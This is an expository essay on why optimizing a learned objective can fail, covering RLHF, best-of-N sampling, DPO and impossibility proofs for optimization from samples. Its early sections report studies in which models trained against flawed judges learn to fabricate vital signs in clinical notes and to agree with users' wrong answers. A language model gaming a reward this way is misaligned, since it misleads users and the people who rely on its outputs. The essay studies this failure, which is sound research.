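# Limits on optimizing objectives that were learned from finite samples

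## Learning an objective and then optimizing it

Many practical problems involve finding the input that maximizes a function nobody can write down. A city wants the fastest route through its traffic, a chemist wants the molecule that binds best, and a software company wants the chatbot reply that users would prefer. The usual approach is to fit a model to past observations of the function, then search for the input that the model scores highest. The fitted model is a *learned objective*. It replaces the true function during the search, so the quality of the result depends on how well the model approximates that function. Developers who train language models on human preferences use this approach too.

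A model predicts well if it is accurate on average over inputs like those in its data, but a search that uses the model succeeds only if the model is accurate at the inputs the search selects, which may be very unusual.

Suppose one language model writes clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a second model, the *reward model*, scores each note. The scores are right for 99% of the notes that the first model typically writes. The other 1% contain invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody measured, and the reward model scores them higher because they look thorough. A sound note has a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, while a fabricated one has a true reward of −1 and a score of +1. Someone who generates 100 notes and keeps the top-scoring one will get a fabricated note whenever the batch contains one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.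 With 500 notes the chance is above 99%, even though the reward model's accuracy has not changed.

Those numbers are invented, but an experiment has shown the same pattern. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write notes under a judge with this weakness. They first had the judge's scoring criteria rewritten using eight labeled notes from the untrained model, which seldom fabricates, and the weakness remained. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after 128 training updates. Quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1, as rated by a stronger language model because physicians were not available to grade thousands of notes.

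### Why a held-out test does not rule this out

Developers normally check a fitted model on held-out data, which are examples they did not use for fitting. These examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a mistake that affects 1% of that distribution lowers accuracy by about 1%. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) points out that this is the right test for predicting events similar to past ones, whereas an optimizer can select any solution.

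The standard mathematical definition of successful learning has the same feature. A class of functions is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") on a distribution D if some algorithm does the following for every function f in the class. Given a number of samples that grows only polynomially in the size of the problem, in 1/ε and in 1/δ, it returns an estimate f̃ with

E over x drawn from D of |f̃(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

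and it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the version with absolute loss that Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, use. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" to ε, the average error that remains.

A model with a small average error can still have a large error on a rare input. If an input x has probability p under D, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p at x. In the clinical example, the reward model is off by 2 on 1% of notes, so its average error is 0.02. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the best of them may have a probability so small that no feasible number of samples would include it. The model can be very wrong about that input and still meet the definition for any ε that anyone could check.

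A related notion, *PMAC learnability* (the M is for "mostly"), requires predictions to be within a fixed factor of the true value on most inputs drawn from D. It also allows large errors on the best inputs, since they may not be among those predicted accurately.

An algorithm has *approximation ratio* α if the solution it returns is always worth at least α times the maximum, so a ratio of 0.5 guarantees at least half the best possible value. In *optimization from samples* (OPS), the algorithm receives polynomially many randomly drawn inputs and their true values, and must return a solution that, with high probability, is worth at least α times the maximum. Balkanski and colleagues proved that a class of functions can be both learnable and easy to maximize when known without being optimizable from samples.

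Training a language model changes its *policy*, written π(y|x), which is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before optimization. It supplies the candidate responses, and training keeps the new model close to it. The natural measure of failure is *regret*, the true reward of some comparison policy minus the true reward of the policy obtained. In the clinical example, the reference policy averages −0.01 and the best-of-100 search averages about −0.63, so the search has a regret of about 0.62 relative to the reference policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead compare with the policy obtained by optimizing the true reward directly, and they penalize both policies for their distance from π_ref.

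### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known method for giving a language model a learned objective. It starts from a model fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and this model usually serves as π_ref.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which the model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. People find this much easier than writing an ideal answer or grading consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer, and that preference is all the reward model will learn from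 the pair.

Turning such bits into a numerical score takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each response has a hidden true reward r*(x, y) and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting then follows the ordinary statistical recipe of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, this amounts to minimizing the average over the dataset of

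−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

In practice r̂ is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

These formulas depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the learned scale has no natural zero. An approximation ratio of one half is therefore meaningless for a Bradley–Terry reward, but regret is still meaningful because it is a difference, which the shift doesn't change. This is one reason results about RLHF and OPS are stated so differently.

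With r̂ in hand, the developer optimizes the policy. Maximizing r̂ outright would push the model toward whatever response scores highest, however strange, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize E over y drawn from π of r̂(x, y) − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors responses that π_ref would rarely give. The number β sets the optimization pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify the penalty as a way to keep the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

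This *KL-regularized* problem has an exact solution,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(β r̂(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this distribution π_β. Substituting its logarithm into the objective turns the objective into (1/β)·(log Z(x) − KL(π‖π_β)). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π_β.

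The solution reweights the reference policy. If one response scores higher than another by a gap g, optimization multiplies the odds between them by exp(βg). A response that π_ref never gives stays at probability zero, but a rare one can quickly become common as β grows. In the clinical example, the fabricated notes start at 1% and score 1 point higher than the sound ones. The fabricated share rises to 2.7% at β = 1, 36% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 8. Real training only approximates this formula, typically with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. Dandapanthula and colleagues list the exact formula among the idealizations in their theory.

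*Best-of-N* sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model. It draws N responses from π_ref, scores each with r̂ and returns the top one. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it uses the extra computation when the user asks the question. The search for a clinical note above was best-of-N with N = 100. N controls how strongly the method optimizes r̂, as β does in training. A larger N makes the batch more likely to include an excellent response, but also more likely to include one the reward model badly overrates. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring responses, the method is called rejection sampling.

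*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. They solved the closed-form expression for the reward:

r̂(x, y) = (1/β)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + (1/β)·log Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference policy and the recorded comparisons:

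−log σ( (1/β)·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))] ).

(Rafailov and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a sampling loop or a scoring model. DPO still has a learned objective that could be wrong, because the log-ratio of the two policies is an implicit reward, and maximum likelihood fits it to the same finite set of comparisons. But DPO fits and optimizes this reward in one step, so nobody can inspect it before the policy has moved toward it.

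### Learned rewards in current training

Developers now train language models with other signals as well as learned rewards. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert divides the later training of language models into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer, and developers use them mainly for mathematics and code. The program may define quality too narrowly, but it isn't estimated from a sample of preferences. Learned rewards are the main signal in the preference stage, where tone, helpfulness and style matter and no program can check them.

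Much of the feedback no longer comes from people. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model picks the better of two responses according to written principles, and its choices replace the human labels. The split between human and synthetic preference data behind the latest models is not public, according to Lambert. Developers also use rubrics for open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a model judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest artifacts for a museum exhibit, with ten criteria ranging from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to consistent formatting. Such a judge need not be fitted to comparisons for the task at hand, but developers still validate it on a limited sample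 of responses and then optimize against it, so its accuracy at the optimum can also differ from its average accuracy.

### Too little data, misplaced data and wrong labels

When a trained model scores well on r̂ and badly on r*, there are three common explanations, and they call for different repairs.

If there are too few samples, the estimate r̂ is noisy even on ordinary responses, and more comparisons of the same kind will fix this. Under standard conditions, the error of a Bradley–Terry estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves the error.

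The samples may come from the wrong distribution. r̂ can then be excellent on the responses the reference policy usually produces but wrong on those that optimization will favor, and more data from the same source helps only slowly. In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues had a model answer trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and scored it with a judge that rewards agreement. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true label wherever they had one. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. The same number of labels from a distribution that produces wrong answers half the time reduced it to 2.1%.

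The labels may also measure the wrong thing. Annotators may reward confidence or length, their standards may drift over a long session, and the screen layout may influence them. When a model judge supplies the labels, its biases replace those of the annotators. No amount of data from any source fixes this, because r̂ converges to the wrong quantity.

A single case can involve more than one of these. The clinical judge's preference for well-documented vital signs was a fault in what it measured. The eight labels meant to correct it recorded the reference rating directly, but they failed because they fell on notes that did not show the fault. The theory of optimization from samples excludes faulty labels by assuming that each sample gives the exact value of the unknown function, so any failure must come from how many samples there are or where they fall.

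## Functions that can be learned but not optimized from samples

Suppose a company can afford to advertise in ten newsletters and wants to reach as many people as possible. It does not know who subscribes to which newsletters, but it has records of many past campaigns, each listing the newsletters used and the exact number of people reached.

Forty of the newsletters are local, in four groups of ten. In the good group, each newsletter goes to a different town. In each of the three bad groups, all ten go to the same town. No two groups share a town. Every town has 1,000 subscribers, and each local newsletter reaches everyone in its town. The good group therefore reaches 10,000 people, the most any campaign of ten can reach, while each bad group reaches 1,000.

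A past campaign with at most one newsletter from each group cannot show which group is good, because each newsletter added one new town either way. Two newsletters from the same group would show whether that group is good, since they reach 2,000 people if it is and 1,000 if it isn't. To hide this difference, the example mixes the forty local newsletters with 999,960 national ones, each with one subscriber in each of the 13 towns. Small random campaigns will then seldom include two local newsletters from the same group. Large campaigns will include many such pairs, but a campaign that used 20,000 national newsletters almost certainly reached everybody, so its record shows 13,000 people whichever local newsletters it included. The national newsletters are still useless to a company with a budget of ten, because ten of them reach at most 130 people.

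The company could use such records to predict the reach of nearly any similar campaign, because the reach rarely depends on which group is good. But it still could not choose a good campaign. Putting all ten advertisements in one group picked at random reaches 3.25 towns on average, and spreading them over all four groups reaches 5.5. The loss grows with the size of the problem. With 100 groups of 10,000 newsletters and a budget of 10,000, the best campaign reaches 10,000 towns, while an even spread reaches 199, or about 2% of the maximum.

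### What an algorithm has to achieve

Balkanski and colleagues proved that a standard class of functions behaves like this, for every way of drawing the samples. Their setting has a ground set N of n elements (the newsletters), an unknown function f that gives each subset of N a value, and a budget k on the number of elements chosen. A class of functions is *α-optimizable from samples* over a distribution D if some algorithm does the following for every f in the class. It receives polynomially many pairs (S₁, f(S₁)), …, (S_m, f(S_m)), with the sets drawn independently from D, and returns a set S of at most k elements such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

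E[f(S)] ≥ α · max f(T) over all sets T with at most k elements.

The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, and δ is a constant below 1.

The definition applies to one distribution D at a time. If it required success on every distribution, no interesting class would qualify, because one possible distribution always returns the empty set. A positive result therefore needs only one helpful D, while an impossibility result has to cover every D, including one designed to be as informative as possible for the class.

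The algorithm may also use unlimited computing time, so any failure must come from a lack of information in the samples.

Finally, the benchmark is the best of all sets that fit the budget, whether or not anything like it appears in the data. Matching the best *sampled* set would be trivial, because the algorithm could return the sample with the highest recorded value that fits the budget. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of choosing people to spread a message through a social network. The best group may never have started a cascade together, and the hope is to identify it from data on other groups.

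### Set-coverage functions and the greedy algorithm

The newsletter example is a *set-coverage function*. Each element covers some items, each item has a non-negative weight, and the value of a set of elements is the total weight of the items that at least one element in the set covers. The function is *polynomial-sized* if the number of items is polynomial in n.

Set-coverage functions are *monotone*, meaning that adding an element never lowers the value. They are also *submodular*, which is the mathematical form of diminishing returns. For any sets S ⊆ T and any element e outside T,

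f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S).

A newsletter adds fewer new readers to a campaign after the campaign has expanded, because the expansion has already reached some of the people the newsletter would have added.

Someone who knows a monotone submodular function can maximize it fairly well with the *greedy algorithm*, which starts from the empty set and adds, k times, whichever element raises the value most. Let OPT be the best value that k elements can achieve, and let X be the greedy set so far. Adding all k optimal elements to X would bring its value to at least OPT. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least OPT − f(X), so at least one of them gains at least (OPT − f(X))/k. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT, which is less than OPT/e, so the greedy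 set achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%.

No algorithm that makes polynomially many *value queries*, in which it names a set and learns its value, can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum for every monotone submodular function. But the 63% guarantee doesn't shrink as the problem grows, and in that sense set-coverage functions are easy to optimize when they are known.

### Why set-coverage functions are learnable

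For learnability, Balkanski and colleagues use the PMAC definition, which Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, introduced for functions with real values. A class is PMAC learnable within a factor c if, from polynomially many samples, an algorithm can produce an estimate f̃ such that

f̃(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ c · f̃(S)

for at least a 1 − ε fraction of sets S drawn from D, and if it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting c = 1 gives the original PAC definition, which demands exact predictions on most inputs. Balcan and Harvey preferred this to a bound on average error because an average does not distinguish a large error on a few inputs from a moderate error on all of them. Their definition has one parameter for the size of the errors and another for how common the bad ones are.

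Submodular functions in general are hard to learn by this standard. Balcan and Harvey showed that for some distributions no algorithm can learn them to within a factor much better than n^(1/3), even if it knows the distribution and can choose which points to query. General submodular functions are therefore a poor test of whether learning a function is enough to optimize it, since a failure to optimize might be due only to the failure to learn.

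Set-coverage functions can be learned much more accurately. Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) proved in *Sketching Valuation Functions* that these functions are PMAC learnable within a factor of 1 + η, for any η > 0 and any distribution. They first compress the function by sampling about 27n²/η² items at random, favoring those that make up a large share of some element's value, and adjusting the items' weights to compensate for the uneven sampling. With high probability, the resulting smaller set-coverage function is within a factor of 1 + η of the original on every subset of N. It can be written in a polynomial number of bits, L, so there are at most 2ᴸ such compressed functions.

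The learner then looks for any summary that agrees with all its samples to within the allowed factor. The summary of the true function always does, so at least one exists. A summary that is wrong on more than an ε fraction of draws from D has a chance below (1 − ε)ʳ of agreeing with r independent samples. Summing over all 2ᴸ summaries, r of the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε is enough to keep the chance that *any* such wrong summary agrees with every sample below δ. The summary the learner finds is therefore probably right on most draws from D.

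The search may take exponential time, so Badanidiyuru and colleagues do not offer this as a practical learning algorithm. The comparison with optimization is still fair, because OPS also places no limit on computing time.

One of the summaries is accurate on every set, but the samples may not be enough to identify it. In the newsletter example there are four candidate functions, one for each group that might be the good one, and all four may fit the records equally well. The learner can then return any of them and still predict new campaigns of the same kind correctly. But if it returns a wrong one, a planner who maximizes it may buy ten newsletters that all go to the same town.

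### The theorem

Balkanski and colleagues proved two bounds for maximizing a set-coverage function when the number of elements is limited. Both hold for polynomially many samples from any distribution.

- With no limit on the number of items, no algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of n^(−1/5+ε), for any constant ε > 0.
- For polynomial-sized functions, no algorithm achieves a ratio better than 2^(−Ω(√log n)).

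The notation Ω(√log n) means at least some positive constant times √log n for large n. The second bound falls more slowly than any fixed power of n, but it does go to zero. So no algorithm can guarantee a fixed positive fraction of the maximum for all n, whether that fraction is 63% or one in a million. The result first appeared in 2015, and Balkanski and colleagues published it in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2022.

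The original bound is 2^(−Ω(√log n)), but Qian and colleagues print it as 2^(−Ω(√n)). The version with √n cannot be right, because a simple algorithm beats it. Some single element is always worth at least 1/k of the maximum. If there are at least n log n samples, each a random set of k elements, one will very probably contain that element. Returning the best sample then guarantees a ratio of 1/k, which is far larger than 2^(−Ω(√n)) when n is large.

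### Making good and bad blocks look alike

The newsletter example does not prove the theorem, because its records can reveal the good group. About one in 220 random campaigns of 5,000 newsletters includes two from the same local group. The national newsletters in such a campaign leave around seven people per town unreached, so the exact total can still reveal whether that group is good. Someone with several thousand records would probably find the good group.

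A larger ground set does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a sample must contain more than ℓ elements of one block before good and bad look different. In the range of sizes that matters, the chance of this is about n^(−εℓ) for some small constant ε. If ℓ is fixed, this chance is one over a polynomial, so polynomially many samples will eventually include such a set. Good and bad must therefore look alike up to a number of elements that grows with n, so that the chance falls below one over every polynomial. Balkanski and colleagues use ℓ = log log n, which grows very slowly but is enough.

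With general submodular functions, it is simple to make good and bad elements look the same. Each good element always adds 1, and each bad element adds 1 until there are log n of them, after which further bad elements add nothing. Good and bad elements are therefore indistinguishable in a set with fewer than log n bad elements. Balkanski and colleagues use these functions to show that no algorithm achieves a ratio of n^(−1/4+ε) when optimizing monotone submodular functions from samples.

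Set-coverage functions cannot behave this way. If no two elements of a block have an item in common, the block's value grows at the same rate however many elements are added. A bad block that levels off must therefore already have overlaps between pairs. The good block must then have the same overlaps in small sets but keep growing in large ones, which Balkanski and colleagues describe as a main technical difficulty of the proof.

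Their solution combines functions of the form

C_p(y) = p · (1 − (1 − 1/p)ʸ),

where y is the number of elements taken from the block. This is the weight covered when the items weigh p in total and each element covers a random 1/p of them. C₁ describes elements that all cover the same item. For larger p the function rises further before leveling off at p.

Two of these functions are enough to give good and bad blocks the same value on one or two elements. The equation y = 2·C₂(y) − C₁(y) holds for y = 1 and y = 2, but not for larger y. Moving the negative term to the other side gives y + C₁(y) for the good block and 2·C₂(y) for the bad one. In the good block, each element covers its own item and one item shared by the whole block. In the bad block, the items have a total weight of 4 and each element covers half of them.

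| Elements taken from the block | Value in the good block | Value in a bad block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.996 |

The general construction repeats this for ℓ elements. It requires coefficients x₁, …, x_ℓ such that the sum of x_j·C_{p_j}(y) equals y for every y from 1 to ℓ, which is a system of ℓ linear equations in ℓ unknowns. Balkanski and colleagues prove that some choice of the numbers p_j gives a solution. The bad function is the sum of the terms with positive coefficients. The good function is y plus the remaining terms with their signs reversed. Every C_p levels off, so the bad function is bounded, while the good function keeps growing because of its y term.

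A closer match raises the ceiling. Using C₁, C₂ and C₃ to extend the match from two elements to three raises it from 4 to 14. Blocks must therefore be much larger than ℓ before the good block stands out.

### Masking elements and the four properties

The full construction divides N at random into r blocks of k elements each, T₁, …, T_r, and a large remainder M of *masking* elements. One block T_i is good and the others are bad. If P is the partition, the value of a set S is

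f(S) = (1 − m(S ∩ M)) · [g(S ∩ T_i) + b(S ∩ T_₋ᵢ)] + m⁺(S ∩ M).

Here g is the value of the good elements, b is the value of the bad ones, and T_₋ᵢ is all the bad blocks together. The masking elements in S cover a fraction m of everything that good and bad elements could cover, and m⁺ is the value of that fraction. When m is 1, the good and bad elements add nothing.

The construction gets this effect by splitting every item into n^(3/5) equal pieces. Each masking element has one randomly chosen piece number and covers the piece with that number in every item. A set with many more than n^(3/5) masking elements almost certainly covers all the pieces, but k masking elements cover at most k of the n^(3/5) pieces in each item.

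The proof needs four properties. In them, "almost always" means that the probability of failure, over the random choice of partition, shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The threshold t separates small samples from large ones.

- *Identical on small samples.* For any fixed set S of at most t elements, the combined value of its good and bad elements is almost always the same whichever block is good.
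- *Masking on large samples.* Any fixed set of at least t elements almost always contains enough masking elements to make m equal to 1.
- *Gap.* A set of k good elements is worth at least α times as much as any k bad elements, and at least α times as much as any k masking elements.
- *Curvature.* The k elements of the good block are worth at least (1 − β)·r times as much as any k/r of them. With β near 0, a 1/r share of the good block brings only about 1/r of its value.

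Ignoring small adjustments to the exponents, k is n^(2/5), r is n^(1/5) and t is n^(3/5). With ten billion elements, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 and a threshold of a million. A random set of a million elements then has an average of about one element in each block. The adjustments lower this average, so a given block almost never contains more than ℓ elements of the set.

These sizes also explain the exponent −1/5 in the theorem. An algorithm that spreads its budget over all r blocks gets 1/r of the good block's value, plus up to r times the ceiling of a bad block. Ignoring the ceiling's slow growth, this second part is about r/k of the maximum. The two fractions are equal when r = √k, and each is then about 1/√k. Larger blocks would make this smaller, but they would also appear more often in samples, so masking would have to begin at a lower threshold. Fewer pieces per item would then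 be needed, and k masking elements would cover a larger share of them. At k = n^(2/5), spreading the budget and choosing masking elements each give about n^(−1/5) of the maximum.

For polynomial-sized functions, the blocks must be much smaller. The exact version of C_p uses a separate item for every possible combination of elements, so it needs exponentially many items. Balkanski and colleagues replace these with about k^ℓ items whose pattern of overlaps looks the same in any set of up to ℓ elements. They construct the pattern from polynomials over a finite field, a standard way to make a small collection look random when only a few members are seen at a time. To keep k^ℓ polynomial in n, they reduce k to 2^(√log n), and they again set r = √k. The exponent √log n comes from the ratio 1/√k.

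### The argument in three steps

When a set S is fixed before the partition is drawn at random, f(S) almost always carries no information about i, the index of the good block. If S is small, good and bad blocks almost always look identical. If S is large, its masking elements almost always hide the difference between them. This holds however S was chosen, as long as the choice did not depend on the partition.

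By the first step, the value of any given set depends on i for only a tiny fraction of partitions. The same bound holds on average over sets drawn from a fixed distribution D, so there must be at least one partition P for which a set drawn from D almost never reveals anything about i. Since the chance of drawing a revealing set is smaller than one over any polynomial, polynomially many samples will very probably include none.

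*A random good block.* Keep this partition and choose i at random from the r blocks. The algorithm receives the same samples whatever i is, so the set S that it returns cannot depend on i. On average it contains at most k/r good elements. Its expected value is therefore at most

g(k/r) + b(S) + m⁺(S) ≤ (1/(r(1 − β)) + 2/α) · g(k),

where g(k) is the value of the whole good block. The first term uses the curvature property, and the second uses the gap property once for the bad elements and once for the masking elements. Some particular i must do at least as badly as the average, and with that i the algorithm gets only a small fraction of what the good block offers.

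The hard function is chosen after the distribution D, so a clever choice of D does not help. The argument holds even if the algorithm's designer knows D, the block size and the formulas for g, b and m.

### What the samples hide

The third step holds even if the algorithm has the exact partition, including which elements are masking elements, and the samples may even reveal this. The algorithm is missing only the index of the good block, which is less than seven bits of information when there are 100 blocks. Older impossibility proofs, which apply to algorithms that choose their own queries, instead depend on the partition itself being hidden.

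Given the partition, an algorithm that could choose its queries would need only r of them to find the missing index. It would ask for the value of each block as a whole and pick the block with the highest value. Balkanski and colleagues point out that polynomially many queries, each chosen in light of earlier answers, are enough to reconstruct *any* polynomial-sized set-coverage function exactly. These functions are therefore not complicated, but random samples almost never include the few sets that would reveal the missing index. The optimum is one of those sets, so a learner can be wrong about it and still count as accurate.

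Richer samples can remove the difficulty. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) shows that a constant-factor guarantee is possible, under certain assumptions about the distribution, when each record lists which items a set covered as well as the total. In the newsletter example, the records would name the towns each campaign reached. Comparing two campaigns that each used a different newsletter from the same group would then show whether the two newsletters go to the same place, even though neither campaign used both.

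### Are the hard functions contrived?

One could reasonably object that the theorem concerns functions constructed to make algorithms fail, and has little bearing on functions that arise in practice. Nobody expects a real advertising problem to have one good block, many bad blocks that look like it on small samples, and a mass of other elements that serve mainly to hide the difference.

Balkanski and colleagues can answer that the class of functions, at least, is not contrived. Researchers use set-coverage functions to summarize documents, place sensors, design auctions and model the spread of influence, and in many of these applications they learn the function from data and then maximize it under a budget. No guarantee holds for all set-coverage functions, even though they are all monotone and submodular, so a guarantee has to rest on some further assumption about the function or the data.

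The result holds even when the underlying sets are known and only the weights of the items remain to be learned. A set-coverage function is then linear in its unknown weights, which is about as simple as a statistical model gets. The newsletter example can be changed to show this. Suppose every local newsletter goes to a town of its own and to a town shared by its whole group, and all the subscriber lists are public. The company still doesn't know which towns contain potential customers. In the good group, the customers live in the ten separate towns, and in each bad group they live in the shared town. Every campaign has the same value as before, so knowing the subscriber lists doesn't help the company choose a better one.

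The hard cases are also common within their family. The averaging in the second step shows that almost every partition produces them, and that the algorithm usually does badly when the good block is chosen at random. But this result applies to a designed family of functions and does not show how often real problems resemble it.

The proof also gives no useful number for a set-coverage problem with a million elements. It bounds the ceiling of a bad block only by ℓ^(O(ℓ⁴)), which is enormous even for small ℓ. If the constant hidden in that expression were 1, the bound for polynomial-sized functions would show a gap between good and bad blocks only when n has more than a quadrillion digits. The estimate is crude, so the true ceiling may be far lower. The simpler construction for general submodular functions has a ceiling of only about 40 for a trillion elements.

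Balkanski and Singer, who helped prove the theorem, later took up the objection in *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions* (Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes the hardness as a worst-case result and attributes it to the algorithm having to compete with the best set anywhere when its information comes only from samples. It proposes a more modest task, in which the algorithm only has to pick a good set from a batch of new draws from D, and proves that a class allows this exactly when it is PMAC learnable. In the newsletter example, the company would choose among random campaigns whose reach it can predict, but a campaign with all ten newsletters of the good group would almost never be among them.

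That is a reasonable task when the options arrive at random, as when a marketer must choose among groups of users who are already sharing something. It doesn't help someone who can choose any set and wants the best one. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves a similar impossibility for convex functions, so the obstacle to this harder task is not limited to set-coverage functions.

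## Minimizing convex and submodular functions from samples

Even when a set-coverage function is known, efficient algorithms can only approximate its maximum, and the greedy algorithm guarantees just 63% of it. Efficient algorithms can, however, find the exact minimum of a known submodular function in polynomial time if any subset is allowed, and they can minimize a known *convex* function to any desired precision. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is a global one.

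Convex and submodular functions cannot, in general, be minimized from samples alone. In *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, Balkanski and Singer (2017) constructed a class of submodular functions with values between 0 and 1 that are PAC learnable on every distribution and easy to minimize once known. Yet with polynomially many samples from any distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a value closer to the minimum than 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. They proved a corresponding result for convex functions in a second paper that year.

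These bounds use the difference from the minimum rather than the ratio to it because the minimum may be zero. In that case, an algorithm could satisfy a ratio bound only by finding an exact minimum.

### One half is what a guess achieves

An algorithm that ignores the data can already get within 1/2 of the minimum. For a submodular function, it flips a coin and returns either the empty set or the full set N. Take any set S. Adding the elements outside S to the empty set raises the value at least as much as adding them to S, so

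f(∅) + f(N) ≤ f(S) + f(N∖S) ≤ f(S) + 1.

For every S, including the minimizer, the coin flip therefore has an expected value of at most f(S)/2 + 1/2, which is at most f(S) + 1/2.

For a convex function on the cube [0,1]ⁿ, the algorithm can return the center. Each point x has a mirror image on the other side of the center, and by convexity the value at the center is at most the average of the values at those two points. That average is again at most f(x) + 1/2. In the worst case, then, polynomially many samples barely improve on the guarantee available without any samples.

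### A hidden minimum

Balkanski and Singer begin with a simple construction for samples drawn uniformly from all subsets. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, of which 100 are good and the rest are bad. The function's value on a set S is 1/2 + |S|/20,000, unless S contains all 100 good elements, in which case the value is the number of bad elements in S divided by 20,000. The minimum is 0, attained by the set of exactly the good elements.

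A uniformly random set contains all 100 good elements with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so in practice every sample has value 1/2 + |S|/20,000. A learner that always predicts this value will almost never be wrong. But an algorithm that doesn't know which elements are good can include all of them only by taking nearly everything, and the full set has value 0.495.

Minimizing a fitted function can give a worse result than guessing. In an example from Balkanski and Singer, half the elements are good and half are bad, with the same rule for the objective value. A fitted function that swaps the two halves will very probably agree with every sample. Its minimizer is the bad half, which has a true value of 3/4, while the full set has a value of 1/4.

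The simple construction fails if the samples are larger. Suppose each sample in the first example contains every element except one, chosen at random. The objective value is about 1 if the missing element is good and about 1/2 if it is bad, so 100,000 samples would very likely be enough to identify all the good elements.

To rule out every distribution, Balkanski and Singer add masking elements, as in the proof for set-coverage functions. With n = 100 million, there are 50 million good elements, 10,000 bad ones and 49,990,000 masking ones. Apart from a slight rescaling to keep costs below 1, the cost of a set with g good and b bad elements follows three rules:

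- If the set contains a masking element, it costs 1 − (g + b)/n.
- If it contains no masking element and fewer than n^(1/4) = 100 good elements, it costs 1/2 + (g + b)/(2√n).
- If it contains no masking element and at least 100 good ones, each good element beyond the first 100 lowers the cost by 1/n, while each bad element raises it by 1/(2√n).

Only the third rule treats good and bad elements differently, and it never applies to sets of fewer than 100 elements. If a set of 100 or more elements is chosen before the random partition, the probability that it contains no masking element is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the same averaging argument as before, every distribution has some partition for which the third rule almost never applies to a sampled set. Balkanski and Singer show that the number of samples needed grows exponentially in n^(1/4).

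Knowing which elements are masking doesn't help here either. Only one in 5,001 of the 50,010,000 other elements is bad, but a bad element raises the objective 5,000 times as much as a good one lowers it. In a large set chosen without knowing which elements are good, the two effects cancel and the objective stays near 1/2. Taking all 50,010,000 gives a value of 0.505, while taking only the good elements gives 0.005.

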